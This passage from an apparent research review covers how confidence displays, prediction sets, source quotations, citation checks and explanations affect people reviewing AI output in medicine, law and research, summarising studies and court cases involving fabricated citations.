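Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 American chatbot users each looked at a screenshot of one exchange about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw no indicator. Others saw a confidence label, a more prominent bubble with the same information, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The researchers set the confidence level, high or low, independently of whether the answer was right.

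The indicators had little effect. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. So even when an answer was marked as low-confidence, which meant 30% in the percentage version, people on average thought it more accurate than not. The confidence labels bore no relation to whether the answers were right, but they affected ratings about as much as correctness did, with right answers averaging 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62.

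Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, percentages produced the lowest initial trust and labels the highest, about an eighth of a standard deviation apart. Neither result shows which is safer, because lower trust can lead users to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones, and the participants made no decision that the researchers could score. Each participant also saw only one example, so nobody could learn how reliable a label was.

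When the researchers revealed whether the chatbot had been right, the differences between indicators disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell furthest when the wrong answer was given with high confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that developers may do better to err towards low confidence. That might protect users' trust, but it would also put warnings on more right answers. Reviewers would then check more right answers and might start to ignore the warnings.

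### Finding the doubtful parts of a long answer

A reviewer may not have time to check every sentence that carries a warning in a long answer. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that turns the warnings into a ranked list. An entry can refer to a word, a sentence, a longer passage or two statements that seem to conflict. Each entry gives the reason for the concern and a suggested next step, such as searching for a source, asking the model to clarify or setting the matter aside.

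Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each reviewed two texts written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as if they were going to pass the texts on to a teammate. They could make up to five checks on each text. For one text they used U-Lens, and for the other they used a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The same trained model estimated support in both versions.

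With U-Lens, people finished in 22 minutes on average instead of 29 and found the work less demanding. On average, they used 0.13 of their five checks on passages that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels. Their judgements about the passages they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference could be due to chance.

U-Lens was much better at directing people to errors than at helping them recognise one. Nearly all the passages participants checked with it contained real errors, yet more than a quarter of their verdicts were wrong. They could open an assigned Wikipedia page or ask a language model, but these sources could not always show whether a passage was correct. A reviewer with better sources might judge the same list of passages more accurately.

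U-Lens also differed from the sentence labels in more than its ranking. It covered smaller and larger units of text, looked for contradictions, and gave reasons and advice. Any of these could account for part of the improvement. Mei and colleagues also left out texts with almost no errors. In such texts, even a good ranking would list many sound passages, so users would waste more checks.

### Lists of possible answers

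A prediction set shows the model's uncertainty through its length. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared such sets with lists that always contained the model's top three answers. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks, with either prediction sets, top-three lists or no help. Participants identified an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to.

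The researchers adjusted the prediction sets to contain the right answer about as often as the top-three lists did. Everyone who received suggestions saw how often those suggestions included the right answer.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-three list contains the right answer | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Prediction set contains the right answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of prediction set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
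| Model's top answer is right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Advantage of sets over top-three lists, in standard deviations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

On all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with prediction sets than with top-three lists, and also more accurate than without help. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. The sets did not consistently make people faster, and they produced synergy only for the photographs. On the other two tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than the people who used its suggestions.

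Most of the benefit came from cases where the prediction set contained a single answer while the top-three list still gave three. In a further round on emotions, Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient method that produced an average of 2.77 answers per set. Accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets contained a single answer. A designer who adopts prediction sets should therefore try to make them short. These results also suggest the simpler alternative of showing the model's top answer with a confidence score, but the experiment did not compare this with prediction sets. Participants also learned the right answer after every trial, and few workplaces could offer that kind of practice in using the sets.

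People given prediction sets chose an answer outside the set about as often as the set missed the right answer. For emotions, both rates were 8%. The matching rates suggest well-judged trust but don't prove it, because people could have gone outside the set when it contained the right answer.

### What a reader should do with a list

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object that nobody has defined the best way to use a prediction set. With calibrated probabilities, a decision-maker who knows nothing relevant beyond what the model knows has a clear rule. She chooses the action *a* with the lowest expected loss:

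$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,L(a,y)$$

Here p(y | x) is the probability of answer *y* for case *x*, and L(a, y) is the loss from taking action *a* if *y* is true. A prediction set doesn't include the probabilities, so she can't apply the rule. She doesn't know whether the answers in the set are about equally likely or one is much more likely than the others.

Hullman and colleagues describe several things the doctor might do instead. The uncertain chest X-ray from the previous section had a 90% prediction set of pneumonia, heart failure and lung cancer. Suppose the doctor, before seeing the set, had put pneumonia at 20%, heart failure at 50%, lung cancer at 10% and no disease at 20%.

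| How she uses the set | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Lung cancer | No disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the set 90% and divides it according to her own estimates | 22.5% | 56.3% | 11.3% | 10% |
| Treats everything in the set as equally likely | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Sees the model's probabilities instead of the set | 41% | 32% | 18% | 9% |

With the first method, she would treat heart failure as the leading diagnosis. With the second, she would have no leading diagnosis, and with the model's probabilities it would be pneumonia. She could also ignore probabilities and choose the action with the least bad worst case:

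$$a^* = \arg\min_a \max_{y \in C} L(a,y)$$

where *C* is the prediction set. That would probably mean looking for cancer straight away. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that prediction sets are optimal for someone who wants to limit the worst case in this way. Many doctors have to weigh ordinary cases as well, and a hospital that feared the worst with every unsure X-ray would order a great many scans.

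The stated rate is also easy to misread. The screen in Cresswell and colleagues' trial showed a 92% probability that the answer was among those listed, as though the average rate applied to that particular comment.

The objection is weaker when the doctor knows something the model doesn't. If she has examined the patient and the model has seen only the X-ray, its probabilities don't account for what she found, and she can do worse by following them than by following her own information. With a set, she weighs the possibilities herself. A set can also help with a specific question. Clinicians interviewed in earlier work, which Hullman and colleagues cite, said they would use one to rule out conditions that made a treatment dangerous. A designer could state that purpose on the screen and add a probability to each item so that the doctor also sees the ranking. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately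 withheld the probabilities, so their trial doesn't show what adding them would do.

### A traffic light beside medical advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested confidence signals on physicians with AI training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, examined whether wrong recommendations worsen such physicians' diagnoses. In the 2026 trial, 72 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

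The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as a baseline for how much to trust it. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

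The abstract gives only this average over all six cases, not the signals' separate effects on the use of wrong and right advice. These separate effects matter in practice, where far fewer than half of recommendations may be wrong. If each case counts equally, the two effects must average 7.6 points. The table shows three ways they could do so, and what each would mean in a clinic where one recommendation in ten is wrong.

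| Effect on cases with right advice | Effect on cases with wrong advice | Average effect in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| 0 | +15.2 | +1.5 |
| −4 | +19.2 | −1.7 |

In the last row, the signals make physicians doubt some good advice. The trial would still show a clear benefit because half of its recommendations were wrong, but the clinic would be slightly worse off on average. The clinic might accept that if the errors its physicians caught were the most dangerous ones.

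The ratings came from three models and not from the answer key, so they were not guaranteed to be informative. But the errors in the trial were deliberate, which probably made them easier for the models to detect. A strong model may rarely make such errors, and other strong models are likely to spot them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may share it and rate the answer green. Before adopting such a system, a hospital should test the ratings on errors that the model made unprompted.

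The group that saw the signals also had more information than the control group, because the ratings gave them a second opinion from three other models. That opinion may have contributed more to the improvement than the traffic-light display did. The same ratings in plain text might have worked equally well, and a sentence explaining what the other models flagged as doubtful might have worked better. The trial also can't separate the effect of the case-by-case ratings from that of the benchmark figure. The ratings seem the more likely cause, since a benchmark figure is the same for every case and can't be used to identify the three wrong recommendations.

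### Choosing a display

For long answers, the evidence favours a short ranked list of passages to check, with a reason and a suggested source for each. This evidence comes from only 18 young volunteers, but the list greatly reduced wasted checks and is easy to try where the system already scores individual claims. For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, showing a set of suggested answers that grows with the model's uncertainty is better than showing a set of constant size. Where a system already shows advice without any uncertainty signal, adding ratings from other models is promising, provided the organisation measures how often the ratings lead reviewers to reject correct advice.

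On current evidence, highlighting words by token probability is a poor safeguard. Step-level scores are risky where reviewers' own research is the main protection against error. A designer could require reviewers to open a source before they see the scores, though none of these experiments tested that. In some cases it may be best to show only the evidence the AI found, without its verdict or confidence. Doing so helped raters in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study.

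There is too little evidence to say whether a number, a phrase or a colour works best. Warren and colleagues compared labels with percentages but measured only opinions, and the physicians saw a number and a colour together. Until someone compares the three formats on real decisions with accurate scores, designers can choose based on the reviewer's task. If the reviewer only has to decide whether to check an answer, a flag at a tested threshold is enough. If the consequences of an error vary from case to case, the reviewer needs a number, with an explanation such as "of 100 past answers with this score, 85 were right".

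It is also unclear whether any of these displays keeps working over long use. The physicians saw only six cases, and the lay participants in the granularity experiment saw only eight. A radiologist might see a green light on thousands of images before the first red one, and by then she may have stopped looking at the light.

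## Linking each claim to its source

A confidence score can help a reviewer find a doubtful claim, but she needs evidence to decide whether the claim is right. Attribution means linking a claim in an AI output to the source passage that should support it. Someone still has to check that the source exists, since some cited sources don't, and judge whether the passage supports the claim.

### How precise a link can be

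Zhang and colleagues note that citations in AI answers typically point to a web page, a whole paper or a section of a guideline. More precise links leave the reviewer with less to read.

| Link to | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|
| A document | Find the relevant part, read it and compare it with the claim |
| A passage | Read the passage and compare it with the claim |
| A verbatim quotation for each claim | Compare two sentences, and open the source if the quotation leaves something out |

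Short quotations omit context. The next sentence of a guideline might exclude patients with a bleeding disorder, and a clinician who sees only the quotation would not know about the exclusion. Clicking on the quotation should therefore open the source at the quoted passage.

### From question to checked answer

Systems that answer from sources usually follow four steps:

1. **Retrieve.** Software picks out passages that may answer the question. A common method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Zhang and colleagues instead had a language model, deepseek-v4-flash, read summaries of the guideline sections and choose among them. It returned fewer sections than BM25 and included the right one more often.
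2. **Answer.** A language model writes an answer from the retrieved text.
3. **Attach.** In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model follows each claim with a marker that holds the section's identifier and a quotation. Other systems add citations after the answer is finished, or select the evidence first and write from it.
4. **Check.** Programs, models or people test the citations.

A program can test exactly whether a link opens, whether a sentence has a citation and whether a quotation occurs in the cited section. The last test needs a rule for what counts as the same text. Zhang and colleagues accepted differences in capitals, symbols and formatting, as well as an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. Allowing ellipses is risky because a loosely written rule could accept "Aspirin is … recommended for this group" as a quotation of "Aspirin is not recommended for this group".

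No program can test exactly whether a passage supports a claim. That takes a person or a language model, and either can misjudge it.

### Four ways a citation can fail

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A chatbot makes up a court case | Look it up in a database |
| The source exists but is irrelevant | A real judgment deals with a different question | Read it |
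| The source supports only part of the claim | The aspirin quotation lacks the starting week | Compare claim and quotation phrase by phrase |
| The source supports the claim, but the model did not use it | The model recalls a dose from training and then finds a quotation that matches | Change the source and see whether the answer changes |

A model may answer from memory and cite a source that happens to agree. A reviewer can't detect this by comparing the claim with the quotation. This doesn't matter if she only wants to know whether the claim has support, but it becomes dangerous when the source changes. If a new edition of a guideline halves a dose, the model may continue to recommend the old dose. A developer can test for this by changing the dose in a copy of the guideline and asking the question again. A system that relies on the guideline should give the changed dose.

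### References that do not exist

Models that write references from memory often invent them. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 by asking them for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 95% for Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct, with GPT-5 at 51%. Switching on web search and step-by-step reasoning made no consistent difference, so designers shouldn't assume that a model with a search tool will look up every reference.

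The problem was worst for recent work, with 99% of references dated 2025 invalid, compared with 28% of those dated 2000. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, found a similar weakness in four older models. When they asked Claude Sonnet for publications from a recent period, the share of its references they could confirm fell from 38% to 12%. Nearly all the references had dates in the requested period, so checking only the dates would have revealed almost no problems.

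Checking whether a reference exists sounds like an exact test, but real references contain typing errors and abbreviations. Zhao and colleagues' program searches two scholarly databases and scores each possible match:

$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v$$

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' surnames, *y* the agreement in year and *v* the similarity of the journal or conference names, each from 0 to 1. The program labels a reference existing if the score is at least 0.85, fabricated if it is below 0.60 and unresolved otherwise. Suppose a model invents a reference whose title is 90% similar to a real one, with the right year and journal but the wrong authors. It scores 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.74 and counts as unresolved.

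The program's labels agreed with human labels on 75 of 100 sampled references. Of the 35 references the program left unresolved, people judged 16 to be fabricated and four to be real. A reviewer should therefore look up unresolved references herself.

False alarms are common when nearly all references are real. Xu and colleagues ran a similar program, which compares only titles, on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from computer science conferences, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants checked these by hand over about a month and found that 1,301 were real publications, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. AI probably contributed to the rise, but people also make such mistakes. Of the invalid references, 136 pointed to real works with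 wrong details, and some of the others date from before ChatGPT.

Asking another language model whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for looking it up in a database. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models web search and 100 references, half of them invalid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. Newer models may do better, but a database lookup takes little effort and gives the reviewer a record she can open.

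### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, shows how often courts have caught errors that such a lookup could have prevented. It mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It omits most unproven allegations and any errors that nobody noticed. The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

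The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. But the latest figures may rise as more cases come to light, and detected errors could also be falling because the remaining ones are harder to detect.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a company's breakdown of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. A database lookup can catch invented cases, and a search of the judgment's text can catch false quotations. If the breakdown is right, these two checks could have caught up to 73% of the errors. The share would probably be smaller among errors that courts have missed, since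 a misrepresented case is harder to notice than an invented one.

Free tools can do the first check. Hicks describes one from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. It doesn't check whether a case supports the point, which takes a careful reading, or whether a later court has overturned the decision. To check for later rulings, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. Hicks also cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to concede. No citation check would find that mistake, because every case in the brief may be real and accurately described.

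Checking a citation protects a lawyer only if the lawyer checks it against a source other than the chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin records that when the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. Three years later, a Louisiana lawyer's clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The Straits Times reports that the judge found seven quotations that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them.

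The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) reports that the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing litigants before it. Her submissions cited cases that didn't exist, made-up paragraphs attributed to genuine judgments, and real cases that were irrelevant or contradicted her argument. The court noted that a cursory look at its database would have revealed many of these errors.

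Opponents and judges don't reliably catch errors that the first lawyer misses. In a Californian custody dispute over a dog, the opposing firm copied two invented citations from the other side's filing into a draft order, which the judge signed (Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026)). In October 2026, a federal appeals court removed a Mississippi judge from a case after his court issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision and misquoted the law in dispute. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used an AI tool to draft the order.

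Legal research tools that retrieve real documents are less likely to invent cases, but they still make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Current tools may do better.

### How much of a claim a quotation covers

When a system answers from a fixed set of documents, invented sources are easy to block, and the main problem becomes claims that their sources only partly support. Zhang and colleagues measured this problem in 14 models. They had gpt-4o-mini write 222 clinical questions from subsections of the four guidelines, so that the guidelines would contain the answers. They ran retrieval only once, so every model worked from the same text.

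They then put each claim through a series of checks, which they call a funnel. A program tested whether the claim had a citation and whether the quotation appeared in the cited section. A language model, deepseek-v4-flash, judged whether the quotation supported all, part or none of the claim. The table gives the percentage of each model's claims that passed each check.

| | gpt-5-mini | claude-opus-5 | kimi-k3 | claude-haiku-4.5 |
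|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 568 | 658 | 661 | 345 |
| Has a citation | 100.0% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 74.8% |
| Has a verbatim quotation | 99.1% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 56.5% |
| Quotation supports at least part | 98.9% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 47.0% |
| Quotation supports everything | 78.3% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 24.9% |
| Supported after a further search | 92.8% | 85.1% | 88.4% | 38.6% |

More than 40% of the claims from the small model claude-haiku-4.5 failed one of the first two checks, because the model left out citations or reworded quotations. Claude-opus-5 copied every quotation exactly, and its failures came at the last check. A developer who tested only for verbatim quotations would rate it almost as highly as gpt-5-mini, the best model in the study, but a clinician who wanted full support for every claim would have to look beyond the quotation for 414 of claude-opus-5's 658 claims, compared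 with 123 of gpt-5-mini's 568.

Most of the shortfall came from details that the quotation didn't mention. In 347 claims, claude-opus-5 added a detail, such as the starting week for aspirin. Another model, glm-5.2, gave doses for two statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) but quoted a sentence that named only the drugs. In 40 other claims, claude-opus-5 made a recommendation sound stronger than the quotation did. It widened the group of patients in nine more and turned an association into a cause in another five. These 54 claims may deserve more of a reviewer's attention than the 347, because an added detail is often correct, whereas a stronger recommendation changes what the guideline advises.

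When deepseek-v4-flash searched the sections that claude-opus-5 had read, it found complete evidence for 316 of the 347 claims, which raised claude-opus-5's score from 37.1% to 85.1%. So claude-opus-5 usually quoted too little of what it had read. A developer could build the same search into the product and attach the extra quotations before the clinician sees the answer. These would show that the guideline supports the claim, but not that the model relied on them when it wrote the answer.

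Two easier remedies are shorter claims and better instructions. Longer claims were fully supported less often, and claude-opus-5 wrote many sentences of more than 35 words. But length doesn't explain everything, since claude-opus-5 also did worse than gpt-5.4 on claims of similar length. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that quotations must support every point of a claim, most of the models improved, but a gap remained.

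These figures come from favourable conditions. In practice, clinicians ask questions that the guidelines don't answer, and a model may then fill the gap from memory. The results also depend on a language model's judgement. Two researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing that model's verdicts, and the model agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.86 and 0.81 for the model with each researcher, and 0.85 between the researchers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No clinicians used the system, so the study can't show whether quotations save time or help anyone catch errors.

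### Research agents and the open web

Models that find their own sources also often give answers that those sources don't fully support. Zhang and colleagues cite SourceCheckup, an audit in which Wu and colleagues used an LLM to judge whether language models' medical answers were supported by the web sources they cited. By that measure, half or more of the responses were not fully supported.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) audited deep-research agents, which search the web many times and write long reports with citations. They gave 130 research questions to 14 models and fetched every page the reports cited. A program tested whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

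| | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and sees pages on the right subject will therefore overestimate how well the sources support the claims. GPT-5 Mini came last among the leading companies' models, although it was the best of the 14 models Zhang and colleagues tested when it worked from supplied guidelines. The two studies measured support differently, but the contrast suggests that developers should test a model on the kind of source it will have to cite.

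An unsupported claim in this audit may still be true. The judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left it uncertain. The scoring may also have been harsh, because when several sentences came before a citation, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all of them, though it may have belonged only to the last.

They also varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two agents could make. The table shows how often the cited pages supported the facts at four of the seven settings.

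| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42, as the number of calls rose from 2 to 150. Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues think that a model confuses its sources when it has to combine too many. Alternatively, more searching may have led to longer passages with a single citation at the end, which their scoring rule would penalise. The smaller fall may also be partly due to chance, because the percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 would fit samples of only a few dozen citations (at 50 calls, for instance, 61.2% could be 30 out of 49).

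Under either explanation, a long search is no reason to trust the citations more. Although the audit didn't test this, a developer could have the agent check each claim against the page it cites before adding it to the report, when there is only one source to consider.

### What helps people check an answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, tested what kind of evidence helps people find wrong answers. They recruited 162 Americans online and showed each 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had made the wrong answers by asking the model, GPT-OSS:20B, for plausible but incorrect ones.

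Participants judged each answer with one of three randomly assigned aids. One group had the full article as a PDF. Another had the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked as closest to the answer. The third could not see the article but had an explanation written by the same language model.

Irons and colleagues report accuracy and overall acceptance, from which one can work out how many wrong answers people accepted. Let *A* be accuracy and *P* the share of all answers that people accepted. Wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected together make up 1 − *A* of the total. Since 70% of the answers were right, the first exceeds the second by *P* − 0.7. The share of wrong answers that people accepted is therefore

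$$\frac{(1-A)+(P-0.7)}{2\times 0.3}$$

The table gives the results, with the calculated figures in the last two rows.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer judged correctly | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
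| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, unlike the differences in acceptance. People who read the AI's explanation were fastest and accepted about three times as many wrong answers as those who read the paragraphs. They also trusted the AI's answers more and were just as confident in their own judgements as the other groups.

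Accuracy would be even more misleading with a better AI. If only 10% of the answers were wrong and people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates, accuracy would be about 92% with the explanation, 89% with the full article and 84% with the paragraphs. The explanation would look like the best aid, although people using it would still accept six in ten wrong answers. An organisation choosing between these aids should weigh the harm of a missed error against that of a needless rejection.

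The explanations were biased because the researchers' prompt asked the model to justify the answer. It usually did, although it sometimes objected to wrong answers. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had reason to treat a one-sided defence as an independent check. A model instructed to look for errors, or to argue both sides, might mislead people less. But the Google DeepMind fact-checking study found a similar pattern with an AI whose task was to reach the right verdict. Its reasoning and verdicts misled raters, but quotations alone did not.

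When an answer was a list or a summary, its evidence could be spread over more of the article than the three retrieved paragraphs covered. People shown the paragraphs accepted fewer of these answers than people shown the full article, perhaps because they rejected what they couldn't confirm. A system could show the paragraphs first and link to the full document, although the experiment didn't test this combination.

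The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and a professional who knows the documents might be harder to mislead. BM25 selected the paragraphs by matching words, so they could just as well contradict a wrong answer as support it. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model selected quotations for its own claims, and a model doing this will tend to pick ones that agree with the claim. For important claims, a designer could show both the model's quotation and a passage from a separate search, so that the reviewer has a chance to see evidence against the claim.

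## Showing the reasoning and keeping a record of it

A quotation can support a single claim, but many answers combine several facts into a conclusion that no source states. To check such an answer, a reviewer needs to see how the AI system got from the evidence to the conclusion. Developers use "traceable reasoning" to mean an explanation, a chain of thought or a log, any of which might help her.

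### Explanations, chains of thought and logs

An explanation is text a model writes to justify its answer to the user. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before or with its answer. A log is a record that ordinary software keeps of the question, the documents retrieved, the model's version and settings, the output, and what people did with the output.

| | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
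|---|---|---|
| Explanation | That there is an argument for the answer, which the reviewer can test | That the model reached the answer this way |
| Chain of thought | What the model wrote on the way to the answer | That the model wrote down everything that influenced the answer |
| Log | Which inputs, actions and versions led to the result | That the result is right |

Suppose a clinic asks why its AI assistant told a patient to start aspirin in the twelfth week of pregnancy. The explanation might describe the risk of preeclampsia, and the chain of thought might mention a guideline. Both could look sensible even if the assistant had retrieved an outdated edition of that guideline, and the clinic would need the log to find the mistake.

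Users often can't read the chain of thought itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). A summary is closer to an explanation, because a model writes it for the reader and may leave things out.

### A trial with radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format of an explanation affects doctors' diagnoses. In late 2025, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words.

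The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, already an old model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis (a list of five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each), or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| | Diagnosis only | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
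|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 80% |
| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows cover cases with right and wrong explanations. For the differential diagnosis, these rows show how often radiologists gave the first diagnosis on the list.

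Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly improved accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but the last row gives little support for this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Radiologists followed wrong suggestions in the differential diagnosis more than twice as often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about diagnoses that aren't on it. These rates come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, though, and GPT-4 was not wrong on the same cases in every format.

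The model's own accuracy may also explain part of the 7.2-point gap between the two groups. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses more than nine times in ten, so the extra correct diagnosis could have raised their average accuracy by nearly 5 points if hardly any of them would have solved that case otherwise. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit by having the model reason step by step but showing doctors only the diagnosis.

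Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. They first ran a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, and radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format. But when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant effect. On those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the step-by-step format, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis, 89.6% with the diagnosis only and 77.6% without AI.

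The format may still matter despite that null result. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and GPT-4 was probably right on nearly all of them, since the radiologists with AI did so well. With so few mistakes to catch, the trial can't show whether reasoning helps a doctor catch one. It is therefore better evidence for prompting a model to reason than for displaying the reasoning. The trial also found augmentation without synergy, since radiologists did better with AI than without it but GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

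### When an explanation helps

Other experiments have found that explanations make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong answers. People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, perhaps because a reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had this flaw.

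Palod and colleagues asked high school graduates who had no means of checking the answers to judge DeepSeek R1's solutions to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person saw eight answers, four of which were wrong. The table shows acceptance rates calculated from the study's reported precision and recall.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
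|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

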